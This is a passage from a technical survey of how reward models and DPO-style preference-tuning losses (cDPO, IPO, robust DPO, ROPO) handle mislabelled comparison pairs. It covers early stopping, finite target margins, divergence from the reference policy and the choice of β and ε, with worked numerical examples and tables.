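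Cohere had worse results than OpenAI. *Command A* reports a "catastrophic collapse" in the reward model's performance on a second pass, even though Cohere trained it with soft labels. The paper attributes the collapse to memorisation. Cohere trains in two stages instead of repeating data. The first is one pass over about 4 million lower-quality pairs, relabelled by a group of reward models, with a peak learning rate of 4 × 10⁻⁵. The second uses about 350,000 high-quality pairs and a peak rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶, so the most reliable labels come last, when each update is small.

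Training for one epoch has become a convention elsewhere. *RLBFF* (2025) trains its Bradley-Terry reward models for one epoch because such models are "known to overfit beyond 1 epoch", citing earlier work. It tries three learning rates but, for a fair comparison, also uses one epoch for its other reward models that output a score directly. It trains its generative reward models, which judge a response by producing text, for three epochs.

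The rule looked less clear-cut when Malik and colleagues tested it by varying the number of passes. Eight of their 18 best reward models had trained for two passes, and reward models trained for several passes didn't inherently produce worse policies. But each of the 18 was the top scorer among several settings and random seeds, and this selection would produce a mixture even if one and two passes were equally good. The result is therefore stronger evidence that a second pass often does little harm than that it helps.

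*A Long Way to Go* (2023) trained reward models until held-out accuracy stopped rising, which usually took one or two passes through the data, and saw no significant fall in accuracy even after five. In *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* (2024), validation loss levelled off during the second pass when training updated only small added matrices (LoRA). The researchers used one pass when they updated the whole network, which they considered more prone to overfitting.

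Some of this disagreement comes from using different metrics. InstructGPT's validation loss got worse, while *A Long Way to Go* tracked accuracy, which can hold steady as margins become inflated. But steady accuracy doesn't guarantee a good policy. Zhu and colleagues found that extra passes reduced reward model accuracy much less on Reddit summaries than on HH-RLHF. On the summaries, the ordinary reward model and one trained with their gradually softened labels differed only slightly in accuracy and loss, but the policies tuned against them differed significantly in gold reward.

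With DPO, developers often adjust the learning rate and the number of pairs rather than the number of passes. *Olmo 3* (2025) tunes the two together, because performance peaked at a point that depended on the task and then fell. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) trained on 100,000, 150,000, 200,000 and all 264,806 of its pairs, and found that a subset was typically slightly better than the full set. One pass over all the available data can therefore be too much. *GAW-PO* (2026), which weights tokens individually in the loss, started from the same 7-billion-parameter model as Olmo 3 Instruct and used about 80% of the same preference dataset. It trained for one pass, but with a learning rate ten times as high.

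| Run | Preference pairs | Updates in one pass | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Olmo 3*, 7B Think | 150,000 | 1,172 | 8 × 10⁻⁸ |
| *Olmo 3*, 32B Think | 200,000 | 1,563 | 7 × 10⁻⁸ |
| *Olmo 3*, 7B Instruct | 260,000 | 2,031 | 1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| *GAW-PO*, 7B Instruct | 209,000 | 1,633 | 1 × 10⁻⁵ |

All four runs use batches of 128 pairs, so the number of updates per pass varies by less than a factor of two, while the learning rate varies by a factor of more than 100. The number of epochs is a poor guide to how far a model has moved unless the learning rate is also given. The values of β are not directly comparable either. Olmo 3 uses β = 5 but applies it to the average log-ratio per token. For 200-token responses, that corresponds to β = 0.025 in the standard DPO loss, compared with 0.1 in *GAW-PO*.

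The decline in Olmo 3's performance may come from the model drifting too far from the reference policy, rather than from fitting wrong labels. Stopping early limits both, so we can't tell which one occurred just because stopping early helps.

### Why stopping works

When all scores start equal, one gradient step on the ordinary loss changes each option's score in proportion to its net wins (Theorem 3.1 of Zhu and colleagues). This happens because the loss pushes the winner of each comparison up by ½ and the loser down by ½. An option that appears in only one comparison therefore moves far less than one with hundreds of net wins.

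The theorem covers a single step on the whole dataset, but the protection can last much longer. In the earlier example, option 1 is the best of three but loses its only comparison with option 3. With very small training steps, the margin between options 1 and 2 comes within 5% of its true value early on. Option 3 ranks first only after about 80 times as much training, so the developer could stop at almost any point in between and still choose the right option.

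Most preference pairs for language models appear only once, so the contrast is instead between features shared by many pairs and features found in few. The weights on the shared features change most early in training, as in the earlier example with 100 pairs.

The choice of loss matters least at the start of training. DPO begins with h = 0 for every pair, so any loss that depends only on h and uses the same target for every pair pushes them all equally hard. Replacing a hard label with a target of 0.9 reduces the first push from 0.5 to 0.4. In plain gradient descent, that has the same effect on the first step as lowering the learning rate by 20%. IPO also changes only the size of the first step. Once pairs have different margins, the losses weight them differently. With hard labels, a pair's push falls from 0.5 to 0.4 when its margin reaches about 0.4, which is an h of about 4 when β is 0.1.

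### A guarantee for short training

Im and Li extend this kind of analysis to a limited number of training steps, during which the loss stays within a constant factor of its starting value. In their two-cluster model, described earlier, each prompt is a point on a sphere, and each cluster follows a von Mises-Fisher distribution, roughly a bell curve on a sphere.

The assumption that the vectors lie on a sphere is fairly realistic, unlike the assumption that responses are one token long. In Llama-3.1-8B, the vectors for the test statements had nearly the same length, with a standard deviation below 1% of the average.

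Under these assumptions, and if the clusters point in sufficiently different directions, the error on new prompts is very likely to stay near zero as long as

ε ≤ ½ − C × [(2 + γ) / γ] × √(log N / N),

where N is the number of pairs, γ measures how tightly each cluster is packed, and C is a constant. To see how the limit behaves, set C to 1. With tight clusters (γ = 2), the limit is a flip rate of 33% for 1,000 pairs and 48% for 100,000. With loose clusters (γ = 1/8), it is 32% for 100,000 pairs, and 1,000 pairs are too few for any guarantee.

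The guarantee covers DPO, IPO and SLiC, but for different lengths of training. The permitted training time is inversely proportional to β² and to the largest curvature of the loss, which is ¼ for DPO and 2 for IPO. At the same β and learning rate, the guarantee lasts eight times as long for DPO, which has no finite target, as for IPO. The difference arises because the proof holds only while the pushes on all pairs stay close to their starting values, and IPO's pushes change faster because they shrink as the margin approaches its target. It doesn't mean that IPO overfits sooner.

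Im and Li leave noise-resistant losses to future work, so their theory can't show whether such a loss would beat ordinary DPO stopped early. It does suggest that a noise-resistant loss may improve little on ordinary DPO in a short run on well-separated data.

### What stopping early costs

Stopping early also leaves correct preferences unlearned. Zhu and colleagues point out that scores after one step may be far from their true values. Rescaling the scores can correct the margins if they are all too small by the same factor, but it can't correct a wrong ranking. The early ranking depends partly on how often each option was compared.

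Stopping early limits learning most for rare features. Suppose 1% of pairs test whether a response gets a drug dose right, and their labels are all correct. If that feature is as strong as one present in every pair, its average gradient is initially a hundredth as large. When the common feature reaches its ideal margin, the model has barely started learning about doses. Stopping then keeps the model from fitting rare labeling errors, but it also keeps it from learning from rare correct labels, and changing the length of training can't prevent the first without the second.

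Stopping early also does not help against a bias that annotators share, such as a preference for long answers, because the model learns it as early as any useful feature.

### Picking the stopping point

Zhu and colleagues select the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss and report its loss on separate test pairs. Before tuning a policy, they also select the reward model with the lowest evaluation loss for each method, so they compare their softened labels with ordinary training stopped at a good point. Comparing the two losses after the same long training run would favour whichever overfits more slowly.

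The validation set can be small. *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* reserves 1% of its 400,000 training pairs (4,000) for validation. If several checkpoints are nearly tied, a cautious choice is the earliest one whose validation loss is within one standard error of the lowest.

Validation loss isn't always the right measure for deciding how long to train. Before training its reward model, OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on example answers written by labellers. The validation loss began to rise after one pass through the data, but further training improved both the scores from the reward model and human ratings. OpenAI trained for 16 passes and selected the final models by their reward scores, which predicted human preferences better than validation loss did.

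Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) warn in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* that DPO's validation loss is only loosely related to the quality of a model's responses. For example, the loss can fall while both responses in a pair become less likely and a worse response becomes more likely. It is safer to generate answers to a set of validation prompts from each promising checkpoint and compare them directly, keeping separate prompts for the final test.

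Meta trained its Llama 2 policies with reinforcement learning for 200 to 400 iterations and used held-out prompts to decide when to stop. This check can miss over-optimisation if the reward model used in training also scores the answers to those prompts. Human judgements, or a second reward model trained on different pairs, provide a better check.

Trying many settings makes the best one look better than it is. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* repeats its best configuration with five random seeds and reports the best run. If five runs are equally good and their measured scores have independent errors, the highest score will be about 1.2 standard errors too high on average. For an accuracy of 70% measured on 1,000 pairs, that is 1.7 percentage points. The inflation is smaller when all the runs use the same test pairs, because they share some of the error, but the selected run should still be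 tested on new pairs. The study tries the same number of settings for each dataset it compares, and a comparison of losses should do the same for each loss.

The learning-rate schedule also complicates the choice, because a checkpoint saved halfway through a long run differs from the end of a short one. InstructGPT and Llama 2 both use a cosine schedule that lowers the rate to 10% of its peak. In a run planned for two passes, the rate after the first pass is still 55% of the peak, and the rates summed over all updates so far are about 1.5 times the total for a complete one-pass run (ignoring warm-up). After using validation to find a candidate length, the developer should rerun training with a schedule that ends there and check the result on the validation set before using the test set.

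## Losses that stop at a finite margin

A loss with a finite target stops increasing each pair's margin once it reaches that target, whereas ending the run stops training on all pairs at once, whatever their margins. Training can therefore continue without making the model ever more confident in the recorded labels. The two best-known losses of this kind are conservative DPO (cDPO), which smooths the labels, and IPO, which sets a target for the log-ratio gap h.

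### Label smoothing

Eric Mitchell, one of DPO's inventors, proposed cDPO in a 2023 note. It replaces the target of 1 with 1 − ε, where ε is the flip rate that the developer assumes. In the form given in *Inducing Robustness in a 2 Dimensional Direct Preference Optimization Paradigm* (2025), the loss is a weighted average of the ordinary loss on the recorded label and the ordinary loss on its reverse:

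loss = −(1 − ε) log σ(m) − ε log σ(−m), with m = βh.

This is the soft-target loss described earlier, with t = 1 − ε. The push on the margin is zero when

m = log[(1 − ε)/ε].

With ε = 0.1, this margin is 2.2, which corresponds to h of about 22 at β = 0.1. The same loss works for a separate reward model, where m is the difference between two rewards.

The formula averages two losses. Averaging the two probabilities instead gives the loss −log[(1 − ε)σ(m) + εσ(−m)], which also allows for flipped labels but keeps falling as m grows, so it has no finite stopping point on a single label. *Inducing Robustness* starts from this loss and then writes down the average of two losses as though they were equivalent.

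Smoothing doesn't undo the effect of flips either. In the earlier example of a 90% preference, flipping 20% of the labels lowered the recorded rate to 74% and DPO's best margin from 2.20 to 1.05. Smoothing with ε = 0.2 has the same average effect as flipping another 20% of the labels, so it lowers the target to 64% and the margin to 0.59, further from the true 2.20. The reason to use smoothing is therefore that the ordinary loss would overshoot on pairs with only one or a few labels.

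### How IPO arrives at its target

Azar and colleagues begin with a general objective that compares a response from the policy with one from the distribution that supplied the comparisons. Training maximises the average of Ψ(probability that the policy's response wins), minus β times the divergence from the reference policy. If Ψ is the log-odds and the Bradley-Terry model holds, the best policy is the same as for DPO. Log-odds have no upper limit, so they outweigh the penalty when one response is always preferred.

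Identity preference optimisation (IPO) is named after the identity function, Ψ(q) = q, which it uses in place of log-odds. The reward for a response is then its win rate w, which can't exceed 1. Raising the win rate from 50% to 60% adds 0.1 to the reward, while raising it from 99% to 99.3% adds 0.003. Under log-odds, each increase adds about the same amount.

The best policy multiplies each reference probability by e^(w/β) and rescales, so the ideal gap between two responses is

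h = [w(first) − w(second)] / β,

which is never more than 1/β. Nobody knows the true win rates, so the practical loss uses single labels. Each recorded preference enters twice. In one direction the response won, which counts as a win rate of 1 and gives a target of 1/β. In the other direction it lost, which gives a target of 0. The average of (h − 1/β)² and h² equals

(h − 1/(2β))²

plus a constant. IPO therefore regresses h to 1/(2β), which is a margin of ½ for any β. The proof that single labels lead to the same policy as true win rates assumes that both responses are independent draws from one distribution. Datasets that take every preferred response from a strong model and every rejected one from a weak model don't meet this condition.

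If many people vote on a pair and a fraction q of them prefer the first response, the best margin under IPO is q − ½. Randomly flipping a fraction ε of the labels multiplies this margin by 1 − 2ε. At a flip rate of 20%, the margin drops from 0.40 to 0.24 for a 90% preference and from 0.10 to 0.06 for a 60% preference. Because every margin shrinks by the same factor, a developer could offset the flips by lowering β. When the best margin is instead the log-odds of q, flips shrink it proportionally more for clear preferences than for close ones, and no single change to β would restore them all.

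### Comparing the stopping points

The table gives the point at which a pair with one label stops, if nothing else affects it.

| Loss | Margin m | h at β = 0.1 | h at β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | No limit | No limit | No limit |
| cDPO, ε = 0.05 | 2.94 | 29.4 | 5.9 |
| cDPO, ε = 0.1 | 2.20 | 22.0 | 4.4 |
| cDPO, ε = 0.2 | 1.39 | 13.9 | 2.8 |
| cDPO, ε = 0.38 | 0.5 | 5 | 1 |
| IPO | 0.5 | 5 | 1 |

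At β = 0.1, IPO changes the ratio between the two responses' probabilities by a factor of about 150, while cDPO with ε = 0.1 changes it by about 3.5 billion. Asadi and colleagues show that IPO is equivalent to training with soft labels of σ(½) and σ(−½), or 0.62 and 0.38. IPO therefore stops at the same margin as cDPO would if the developer assumed that 38% of labels were wrong. However, IPO's margin of ½ comes from using each label in both directions, not from an assumption about wrong labels.

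The margin at which each loss stops also depends on β, so IPO isn't inherently stricter than cDPO. With ε = 0.1 and β = 0.44, cDPO also stops at h = 5. Comparing the losses at equal β therefore partly compares how far each one lets the policy move.

Even when the losses stop at the same margin, they push with different strengths before and after that point. The next table gives the push on a pair's margin as a multiple of the push at m = 0. A negative value means the loss pulls the margin back.

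| Margin | DPO | cDPO, ε = 0.1 | cDPO, ε = 0.38 | IPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 4.1 | 5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.05 | −2.1 | −3 |
| 5 | 0.01 | −0.2 | −3.0 | −9 |

Near the target, IPO and cDPO with ε = 0.38 behave almost the same. Well above it, cDPO's pull back toward the target levels off at about three times the strength of its starting push, while IPO's grows in proportion to the distance. A few pairs with large margins can therefore dominate an IPO update. Those pairs may be correctly labelled and easy for the model, and IPO will still train it to be less confident in them. IPO also pushes hardest on pairs that the model gets badly wrong, where flipped labels are overrepresented.

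A hinge loss such as SLiC, in its standard form max(0, 1 − m), pushes the margin m up with constant strength until it reaches 1, after which the gradient for that pair is zero. Tang, Guo and colleagues place DPO, IPO and SLiC in one family of convex losses, which they call generalized preference optimization, and analyse how each loss's shape determines its regularisation.

### The toy problems in the IPO paper

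Azar and colleagues support their argument with problems that have two, three or four possible responses and no prompts. In the smallest problem, people always prefer the first of two responses, and the reference policy gives each a probability of one half. The table shows the probability that the best policy gives to the preferred response. Azar and colleagues didn't consider cDPO, so its column is an addition.

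| β | DPO | IPO | cDPO, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.993 | Almost 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.62 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.51 | 0.55 |

DPO training ends at the same policy whatever the value of β. With IPO and cDPO, β controls how far the policy moves from the reference policy. This advantage comes from having a finite target margin, not from anything specific to IPO.

The dataset for the three-response problem has one sampled comparison per pair, in which A beats B, B beats C and A beats C. Azar and colleagues trained a policy with each loss for 18,000 steps and repeated every run with ten random seeds. DPO always gave all the probability to A. IPO stayed close to the reference policy when β was large. With a uniform reference policy, the policy that minimizes the IPO loss gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.45, 0.32 and 0.23 at β = 1, and gives A a probability of 0.96 at β = 0.1.

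They also report that DPO removes any response that never wins, and such responses would be common in real data because most responses appear only once. The dataset printed for this test can't be the one they used. In it, A and B each beat the other once and C never appears, so neither loss would move the policy away from uniform.

In the four-response problem, response 1 beats response 2 99% of the time but usually loses to the others, and response 4 beats each of the others 75% of the time. At β = 0.1, IPO chose response 4 and DPO chose response 1. Azar and colleagues attribute DPO's choice to the lopsided 99%. But if every pair gets equal weight, the policy that minimizes DPO's loss ranks responses by total wins. Response 4 wins an average of 2.25 of its three comparisons and response 1 wins 1.49, so DPO should also choose response 4. Unequal sampling or incomplete training might explain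 the reported difference.

None of these problems contains deliberately wrong labels or involves a language model, and the paper leaves language models to future work. They show that β works under IPO, but not that IPO resists noise.

### Memorising every label on target

If a model's IPO loss is zero, every training pair, including those with flipped labels, has a margin of exactly ½ in the direction of its recorded label. In a test with planted flips, the model would match all of the wrong labels, as would a fully trained DPO model.

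In the earlier example of 100 pairs, DPO first learned the shared feature and then memorised the 20 flipped labels through features specific to each pair. cDPO and IPO do the same, because under all three losses the shared feature stops changing only when the loss gradient on each flipped pair is four times that on each clean pair.

The margins settle if training starts from zero and continues to the end with small gradient steps. A new pair has the shared feature and a feature of its own that does not appear in the training data.

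| Loss | Shared margin at first balance | Final margin on training pairs | Final margin on new pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 1.39 | No limit | No limit |
| cDPO, ε = 0.1 | 1.05 | 2.20 | 1.31 |
| cDPO, ε = 0.2 | 0.75 | 1.39 | 0.82 |
| IPO | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.30 |

The models in all four rows rank every new pair correctly, even though they memorised all 20 errors. The finite targets improve their confidence without changing their accuracy. The ideal margin at this flip rate is 1.39, and cDPO with ε = 0.1 happens to end close to it.

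The model does worse when a memorised feature recurs. Suppose a new pair contains the unusual phrase that the model learned from a flipped pair. The shared feature contributes 0.59 times the target in the right direction, and the phrase contributes 1.59 times the target in the wrong direction. The model gets the pair wrong at any finite target, because lowering the target shrinks both contributions by the same factor.

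A finite target helps most when a rare mistake would otherwise dominate the result. In Zhu and colleagues' three-option problem, when option 1 loses its only comparison with option 3, DPO gives option 3 all the probability. IPO also ranks option 3 first, with a margin of ½ over option 1. With a uniform reference policy and β = 1, IPO gives option 3 a probability of 0.48 and option 1 a probability of 0.29, which is a tolerable error. The finite target limits the damage only if β is large enough, however, and with β = 0.1 option 3 gets 99% of the probability.

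### One target for every pair

In their usual form, both losses set the same target margin for every pair, whether people all agree on it or split evenly, and whether its label is clean or flipped. Early in training, high loss or a small margin can partly separate flipped labels from clean ones, but these measures no longer distinguish them once every pair has reached the target.

The target is also relative to the reference policy, which can help or hurt. Suppose the reference policy already favours the better of two responses by 10 in log-probability, and the label is wrong. At β = 0.1, IPO moves the gap by 5 towards the worse response, so the tuned model still favours the better one. cDPO with ε = 0.1 moves it by 22 and reverses the order. But if the label is right and the reference policy favours the worse response by 10, IPO stops while the model still favours that response. Kyunghyun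 Cho similarly observes in *Continued musing on DPO* that training with a margin set relative to the starting model need not correct pairs which that model ranks wrongly.

*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) raises another objection, that a policy trained with cDPO can fit the distribution of preferences accurately and still assign its highest probability to a low-reward response. A training target that helps a model predict people's preferences may therefore not help it produce good answers. A reward model needs well-calibrated margins more than a policy does.

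The target margin could instead vary from pair to pair. *Robust Preference Optimization* (2024) trains the policy to match the reward differences given by a separate reward model, but acknowledges that getting a reliable reward model from noisy preferences is itself a problem.

### Responses that nobody compared

A finite h limits the ratio between two probabilities but not their sum. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) uses this to prove that IPO can move arbitrarily far from the reference policy.

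Their counterexample has three responses. The reference policy gives the first two a probability of one half each and never produces the third, so the dataset contains no comparisons with it. If people always prefer the first response and β is 0.1, IPO requires the first to be about 148 times as likely as the second. A policy that gives the three responses 14.8%, 0.1% and 85.1% meets this requirement exactly. Its loss is as low as IPO's loss can go, yet its divergence from the reference policy is infinite, because it often produces something that the reference policy never would. (The printed proof gives the log of the required ratio as p/β, where p is the preference rate. It should be (p − ½)/β, but the argument works with either.)

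A language model gives every possible text some probability, so the divergence would be finite in practice, but it could still be very large. If the reference policy gives the third response a probability of one in a billion, the policy above has a divergence of about 17. A policy that meets the same target using only the first two responses has a divergence of 0.65, but the IPO loss is the same for both.

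Azar and colleagues' proof that IPO has a single best policy requires the comparisons to cover every response that the reference policy can produce. In an appendix, they give an example with infinitely many solutions when one response is missing. Song and colleagues prove that for both IPO and DPO, some of the solutions can then be arbitrarily far from the reference policy, and they conjecture that the same holds for similar losses. The result follows directly for cDPO, because that loss also depends only on h.

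They also prove that full coverage would be enough for DPO. Full coverage means that, for some constant C, no policy makes any response more than C times as likely as the reference policy does. The guarantee weakens in proportion to C. If the reference policy gives the tokens of a 200-token response an average probability of one half, C must be at least 2²⁰⁰, or about 10⁶⁰, so the guarantee has no practical value for long answers.

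### What can keep the policy close

The proof shows that a bad policy is among those that minimize IPO's loss, but training may never reach it. If each response has its own score and training starts from the reference policy, every gradient step raises the preferred response's score and lowers the rejected response's by the same amount. At h = 5, these scores have moved by +2.5 and −2.5. The third response's score hasn't changed, but its probability has fallen about sixfold. In this simple setting, starting at the reference policy is enough to prevent the drift.

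A language model doesn't score each response separately, so training can move uncompared responses in either direction through shared features. Song and colleagues give an example in which three responses lie on a line in feature space, with the second halfway between the other two, and only the first two appear in the data. If training raises the second above the first by 5, it must also raise the third above the second by 5, because the difference in features is the same. The target is then finite for all three responses, and the policy can correctly favour the third even though nobody compared it. (The rewards as printed would make the third response the worst of the three, but swapping the two reward weights makes the example work as described.) A flipped label would push the third response down in the same way.

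They tested this with 100 responses, each described by 16 features, and 10,000 comparisons among the first 50. DPO made the best response more likely, though it was outside those 50, and made the preferred responses in the data less likely. A drop in the preferred responses' probability can therefore be harmless if a better response gains that probability. In a second experiment, the 500 responses shared no features, and DPO made the half that was never compared more likely on average, regardless of quality. That result must depend on details of the setup, because plain gradient steps on separate scores, starting from a uniform policy, can't reduce the compared responses' total probability. Neither experiment included IPO or cDPO.

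Penalising divergence on responses that the policy itself generates is more dependable, and reinforcement learning already does this. Song and colleagues prove that if a reward model's scores stay between −R and R, the best policy's divergence is at most 2R/β. This limit is loose but finite. For scores between −5 and 5 and β = 0.1, it is 100.

HyPO, a method from Song and colleagues, adds a penalty to DPO for diverging from the reference policy. It measures the divergence on responses sampled from the current policy and needs no reward model or new labels. On Reddit summaries with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, it lowered the divergence from 69 to 49 and raised the win rate, as judged by GPT-4, from 44.4% to 50.5%. It also stayed closer to the reference policy than DPO did over five passes through the data. The extra sampling slows training, and in a separate experiment on general chat, one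 pass took 18 hours instead of three. The penalty doesn't depend on DPO's loss, so it could be combined with IPO or cDPO, although Song and colleagues didn't try this.

Asadi and colleagues propose penalizing changes in the sum of the two responses' log-probabilities, a constraint that takes less compute because it needs no sampling. Combined with a finite target, this would fix both probabilities instead of just their ratio. At h = 5, the preferred response's log-probability rises by 2.5 and the other's falls by 2.5. The penalty only affects responses in the dataset, so it doesn't directly control how the remaining probability is divided.

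### Choosing β and ε

The right β for IPO depends on how the software measures h. Azar and colleagues use the probability of the whole response. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, which covers a widely used preference-tuning library, says that its IPO loss averages log-likelihoods over the response, while its DPO loss sums them. With averaging, β = 0.1 sets the target of 1/(2β) at a gap of 5 per token, or about 1,000 in total for two responses of 200 tokens each. Training is unlikely to get near that, so the target would put almost no limit on the policy. For responses of this length, a total gap of 5 would require β = 20.

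At the start of training with β = 0.1, the slope of the IPO loss (h − 1/(2β))² with respect to h is 200 times that of the DPO loss. Optimisers such as Adam compensate for much of this difference, but a learning rate tuned for DPO may still be wrong for IPO.

For cDPO, the estimated flip rate is the best value of ε only in special cases. If a pair shares no features with any other, the best ε is the chance that a second label would disagree with the first. With a true preference rate of 0.8, that is 0.32. If many pairs share the same features, their labels already average out, and the best ε is close to zero. Real data lies between these cases, so a reasonable approach is to try several values from zero up to the measured disagreement rate and choose the one with the lowest held-out loss. The setting is easy to overlook because PyTorch's *DPOLoss* leaves smoothing off by default. Hugging Face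 accepts values from 0 to 0.5. At 0.5 the target margin is zero, so the model learns nothing from the labels.

Changing ε also changes how far the policy can move. At β = 0.1, lowering ε from 0.2 to 0.1 raises the final h from 13.9 to 22. A developer can test the effect of smoothing separately by raising β to 0.16, which keeps the final h near 13.9. The developer can then tune β on the quality of generated answers and their divergence from the reference policy.

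IPO has only one of these two settings. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization* defines a smoothed version called conservative IPO. But when ε is the same for every pair, this is equivalent to ordinary IPO with β divided by 1 − 2ε. For example, with ε = 0.1, a β of 0.1 becomes 0.125.

The distribution of h at the end of a run is also worth recording. If β = 0.1 and most pairs finish with h near 3, cDPO's target of 22 has had little effect, and the length of training is still the main limit on h.

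## Losses and filters that correct for mislabelled pairs

cDPO and IPO limit how far one label can move the model, but they treat right and wrong labels alike. Other methods try to undo the effect of the flips, either on average or label by label. Those that work label by label have a harder task, because a wrong label looks much like a correct label on a difficult pair, or like the honest vote of a minority.

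### Subtracting the reversed label

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, assume that the flip rate ε is known and below one half. Where cDPO adds the loss on the reversed label, their robust DPO subtracts it:

loss = [(1 − ε) L(recorded) − ε L(reversed)] / (1 − 2ε),

where L is the ordinary DPO loss.

On average, the corrected loss equals the loss on clean labels. Suppose L₊ is the loss on the true label and L₋ is the loss on its reverse. The numerator is (1 − ε)L₊ − εL₋ when the recorded label is correct, which has probability 1 − ε, and (1 − ε)L₋ − εL₊ when it is flipped, which has probability ε. When we weight these by their probabilities and add them, the L₋ terms cancel, leaving ((1 − ε)² − ε²)L₊, which simplifies to (1 − 2ε)L₊. Dividing by 1 − 2ε then gives L₊.

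A pair with a margin of 2.2 in the true direction has a clean loss of 0.105. If 20% of labels are flipped (ε = 0.2), the robust loss for that pair is −0.628 when its label is right and 3.038 when it is flipped. Weighted 80% and 20%, these values average to 0.105, but both are far from it, so the estimate needs more data to converge.

Chowdhury and colleagues quantify this drawback. When training adjusts only the last layer, their bound on the error in the learned weights is proportional to 1/(1 − 2ε) and inversely proportional to the square root of the number of pairs. Noisy labels therefore need 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many pairs as clean labels for the same guarantee, which is 1.6 times as many at ε = 0.1 and 25 times as many at ε = 0.4. The same factor applies to repeated votes on a nearly even pair. Because this compares two upper bounds, a real run could need fewer or more extra pairs.

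### Why the push never stops

The logistic loss on a reversed label exceeds the loss on the recorded one by exactly the margin m. Both corrections therefore reduce to the ordinary loss plus a straight line:

cDPO: −log σ(m) + εm

robust DPO: −log σ(m) − [ε / (1 − 2ε)] m

The linear term increases the loss at large margins in cDPO and decreases it in robust DPO. The table gives the resulting push on the margin at ε = 0.2.

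| Margin towards the recorded label | DPO | cDPO | Robust DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2.2 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 1.23 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.83 |
| 2.2 | 0.10 | −0.10 | 0.43 |
| 5 | 0.007 | −0.19 | 0.34 |

Robust DPO gives each pair's gradient the weight DPO would give it plus ε/(1 − 2ε), where ε is the assumed rate of flipped labels. When ε is 0.2, the added term is one third, and the weight never falls below that. Flipped pairs therefore also get more weight than under DPO, as Chowdhury and colleagues acknowledge. They rely on correct labels outnumbering wrong ones, so that the average update still goes in the right direction.

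For a single label, the robust loss falls towards minus infinity as the margin grows. The theorem avoids this by assuming that the weights and scores are bounded. Its error bound grows quickly as the limit on scores is relaxed, by a factor of more than 13 when the largest possible margin rises from 2.2 to 5. A language model has no built-in limit on its scores, so the learning rate and the length of training have to limit them.

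The method is also sensitive to a wrong ε, particularly one that is too high. With unlimited votes, its best prediction is the earlier correction for flips, (q − ε)/(1 − 2ε). For example, flipping 20% of labels lowers a 90% preference to a recorded rate q of 0.74. Setting ε to 0.2 recovers 0.9, while 0.1 gives 0.8, which is somewhat too low. Setting it to 0.3 gives 1.1, which no probability can reach, so the margin grows without limit. In practice, Chowdhury and colleagues tune ε. On Anthropic's helpful and harmless dialogues, they tried values from 0.1 to 0.4, and 0.1 worked best.

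### Removing bias and limiting the margin

The two aims lead to different results in the earlier example of 100 pairs, 20 of them mislabelled. DPO, cDPO and IPO all end up matching the wrong labels, but robust DPO with ε = 0.2 doesn't. If robust DPO training starts from zero and takes small steps, each mislabelled pair settles at a margin of about 2.7 in the true direction. The model then gives the pair's recorded label a probability of only 6%, however long training lasts.

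This happens because the constant part of the push, one third per pair, adds up on the shared feature. Eighty pairs push that feature one way and 20 push it the other, for a net push of 20, while each pair's own feature gets only one third. The drawback is that the margins on correctly labelled pairs and on new pairs keep growing. That does no harm here because the true preference is certain. If people preferred these responses only nine times in ten, the shared margin would pass the ideal 2.2 and keep growing, so the model would resist memorisation but become badly overconfident.

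The resistance also depends on how many pairs share the feature. If only five pairs share it and one is flipped, the flipped pair ends with a margin of 0.7 in the wrong direction. If a flipped pair shares nothing with the others, its margin grows without limit, and faster than under DPO. Removing bias is therefore useful where many labels affect the same weights and limiting the margin is useful where few do, and preference data contains both cases.

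The conflict is smaller with IPO. Chowdhury and colleagues note that their correction also works for other losses. Applying it to IPO moves the target margin from ½ to 1/(2(1 − 2ε)), or 0.83 at ε = 0.2, so the target stays finite. A developer can make the same adjustment by lowering β.

### Losses that discount implausible pairs

Robust DPO pushes hardest on the pairs that the model most contradicts. The opposite approach is to suspect those pairs and push them less.

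The simplest such loss is σ(−m), the probability that the model gives to the reversed label. It is symmetric, meaning that the losses on a label and on its reverse always add up to the same number, here 1. If L is the loss on the true label, the expected loss with flips is

(1 − ε)L + ε(1 − L) = ε + (1 − 2ε)L.

Flipped labels shift and shrink the loss but don't move its minimum, as long as the flip rate ε is below one half. The developer therefore doesn't need to know the flip rate.

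Liang and colleagues' method, ROPO, adds this term to the DPO loss. Apart from a constant factor, its loss is −log σ(m) + ασ(−m), with α = 14 in their main experiments. The loss from the previous section that averages two probabilities, −log[(1 − ε)σ(m) + εσ(−m)], also discounts implausible pairs. The table gives each push as a multiple of its value at a margin of zero.

| Margin | DPO | ROPO, α = 14 | σ(−m) alone | Averaged probabilities, ε = 0.2 |
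|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 2.0 | 0.27 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| −2.2 | 1.8 | 0.54 | 0.36 | 0.69 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2.2 | 0.2 | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |

A label has little influence once the model gives it a very low probability. Hölder-DPO, another recent loss, similarly removes the influence of extreme outliers without needing the noise rate.

The loss σ(−m) discards the strength of preferences. With unlimited votes, its best prediction is 100% for whichever response the majority prefers, whether the vote is 60 to 40 or unanimous. Liang and colleagues keep some of the DPO loss partly for this reason, since its softer predictions could help to avoid discrimination against minorities. The averaged-probabilities loss can't fall to minus infinity, and its best prediction is the true preference rate, as with robust DPO. But it needs an estimate of ε, and because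 it isn't convex, training can leave a pair ranked the wrong way with almost no gradient to correct it.

None of these losses can discount any pair at the start of DPO, when every margin is zero. Later discounts depend on what the model has learned from other pairs. If most labels for some kind of pair share a mistake, the model learns the mistake and then discounts the few correct labels.

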